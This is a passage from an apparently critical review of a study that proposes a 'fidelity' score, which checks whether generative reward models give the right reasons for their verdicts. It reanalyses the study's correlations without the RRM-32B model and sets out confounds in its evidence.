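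Training the smaller model on verdicts raised its accuracy on these pairs by 6.5 points, but the policy trained with it ended slightly worse. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that a reward model's benchmark score can rise without improving the policy. At both sizes, R-Align improved the policy by about 2 points over training on verdicts. Most of the advantage came from WildBench and Arena-Hard, two tests of general chat. On the instruction-following test IFBench, the smaller R-Align model's policy did worse, scoring 26.9 against 30.3.

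Lai and colleagues report that the fidelity score correlates much more strongly than accuracy with the policies' results. Their published figures are consistent with seven reward models, the six in the table and RRM-32B, and imply that the policy trained with RRM-32B averaged about 55. RRM-32B strongly influences these correlations because its accuracy is ordinary but its policy's result is by far the worst. The last two columns show correlations calculated from the published scores of the other six models.

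| Benchmark | Accuracy, reported | Fidelity, reported | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still comes first on all three benchmarks, but its lead shrinks from very large to moderate. Six models are too few to show that 0.90 is really higher than 0.81. The contrast between 0.37 and 0.95 therefore depends on one failed training run, and the reasons may not have caused the failure. RRM-32B is also the only one of the seven not built on a Qwen3 model, while the policy is Qwen3-8B. Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch can be enough to spoil PPO training.

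Another problem is that the R-Align models learned from explanations by Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, while the models trained on verdicts did not. The policies trained with them may have improved because the reward models received more information in training, and any extra guidance from a strong model might have helped as much. A fairer comparison would give the other models equally rich supervision that does not concern reasons.

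The reference explanations, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote, are also open to doubt. Nobody recorded the reasons for the PPE votes, so each reference for them is a guess at what could justify the vote, even if the vote was careless. Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether other models' explanations matched the references, and its own rate of spurious correctness is by far the lowest, between 1.6% and 5.6%. Lai and colleagues checked its verdicts against human annotators. That check supports its ability to compare two explanations, but it can't establish that a reference gives the true reason for a person's vote.

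Lai and colleagues acknowledge that one pair may have several valid justifications. They answer that strong models such as GPT-5 rarely fail the check, which suggests that the decisive points are usually clear. Strong models may also rarely fail because they tend to mention the same points as one another.

The team that proposed the fidelity score produced all of this evidence for it, and trained four of the seven reward models used to validate it. Independent confirmation would need generative reward models from several developers, references written by people or by a different language model, and policies from more than one family. Even if the score passes such a test, it can't be used on ordinary reward models, which give no reasons. All 17 reward models in the PPO experiment were ordinary ones.
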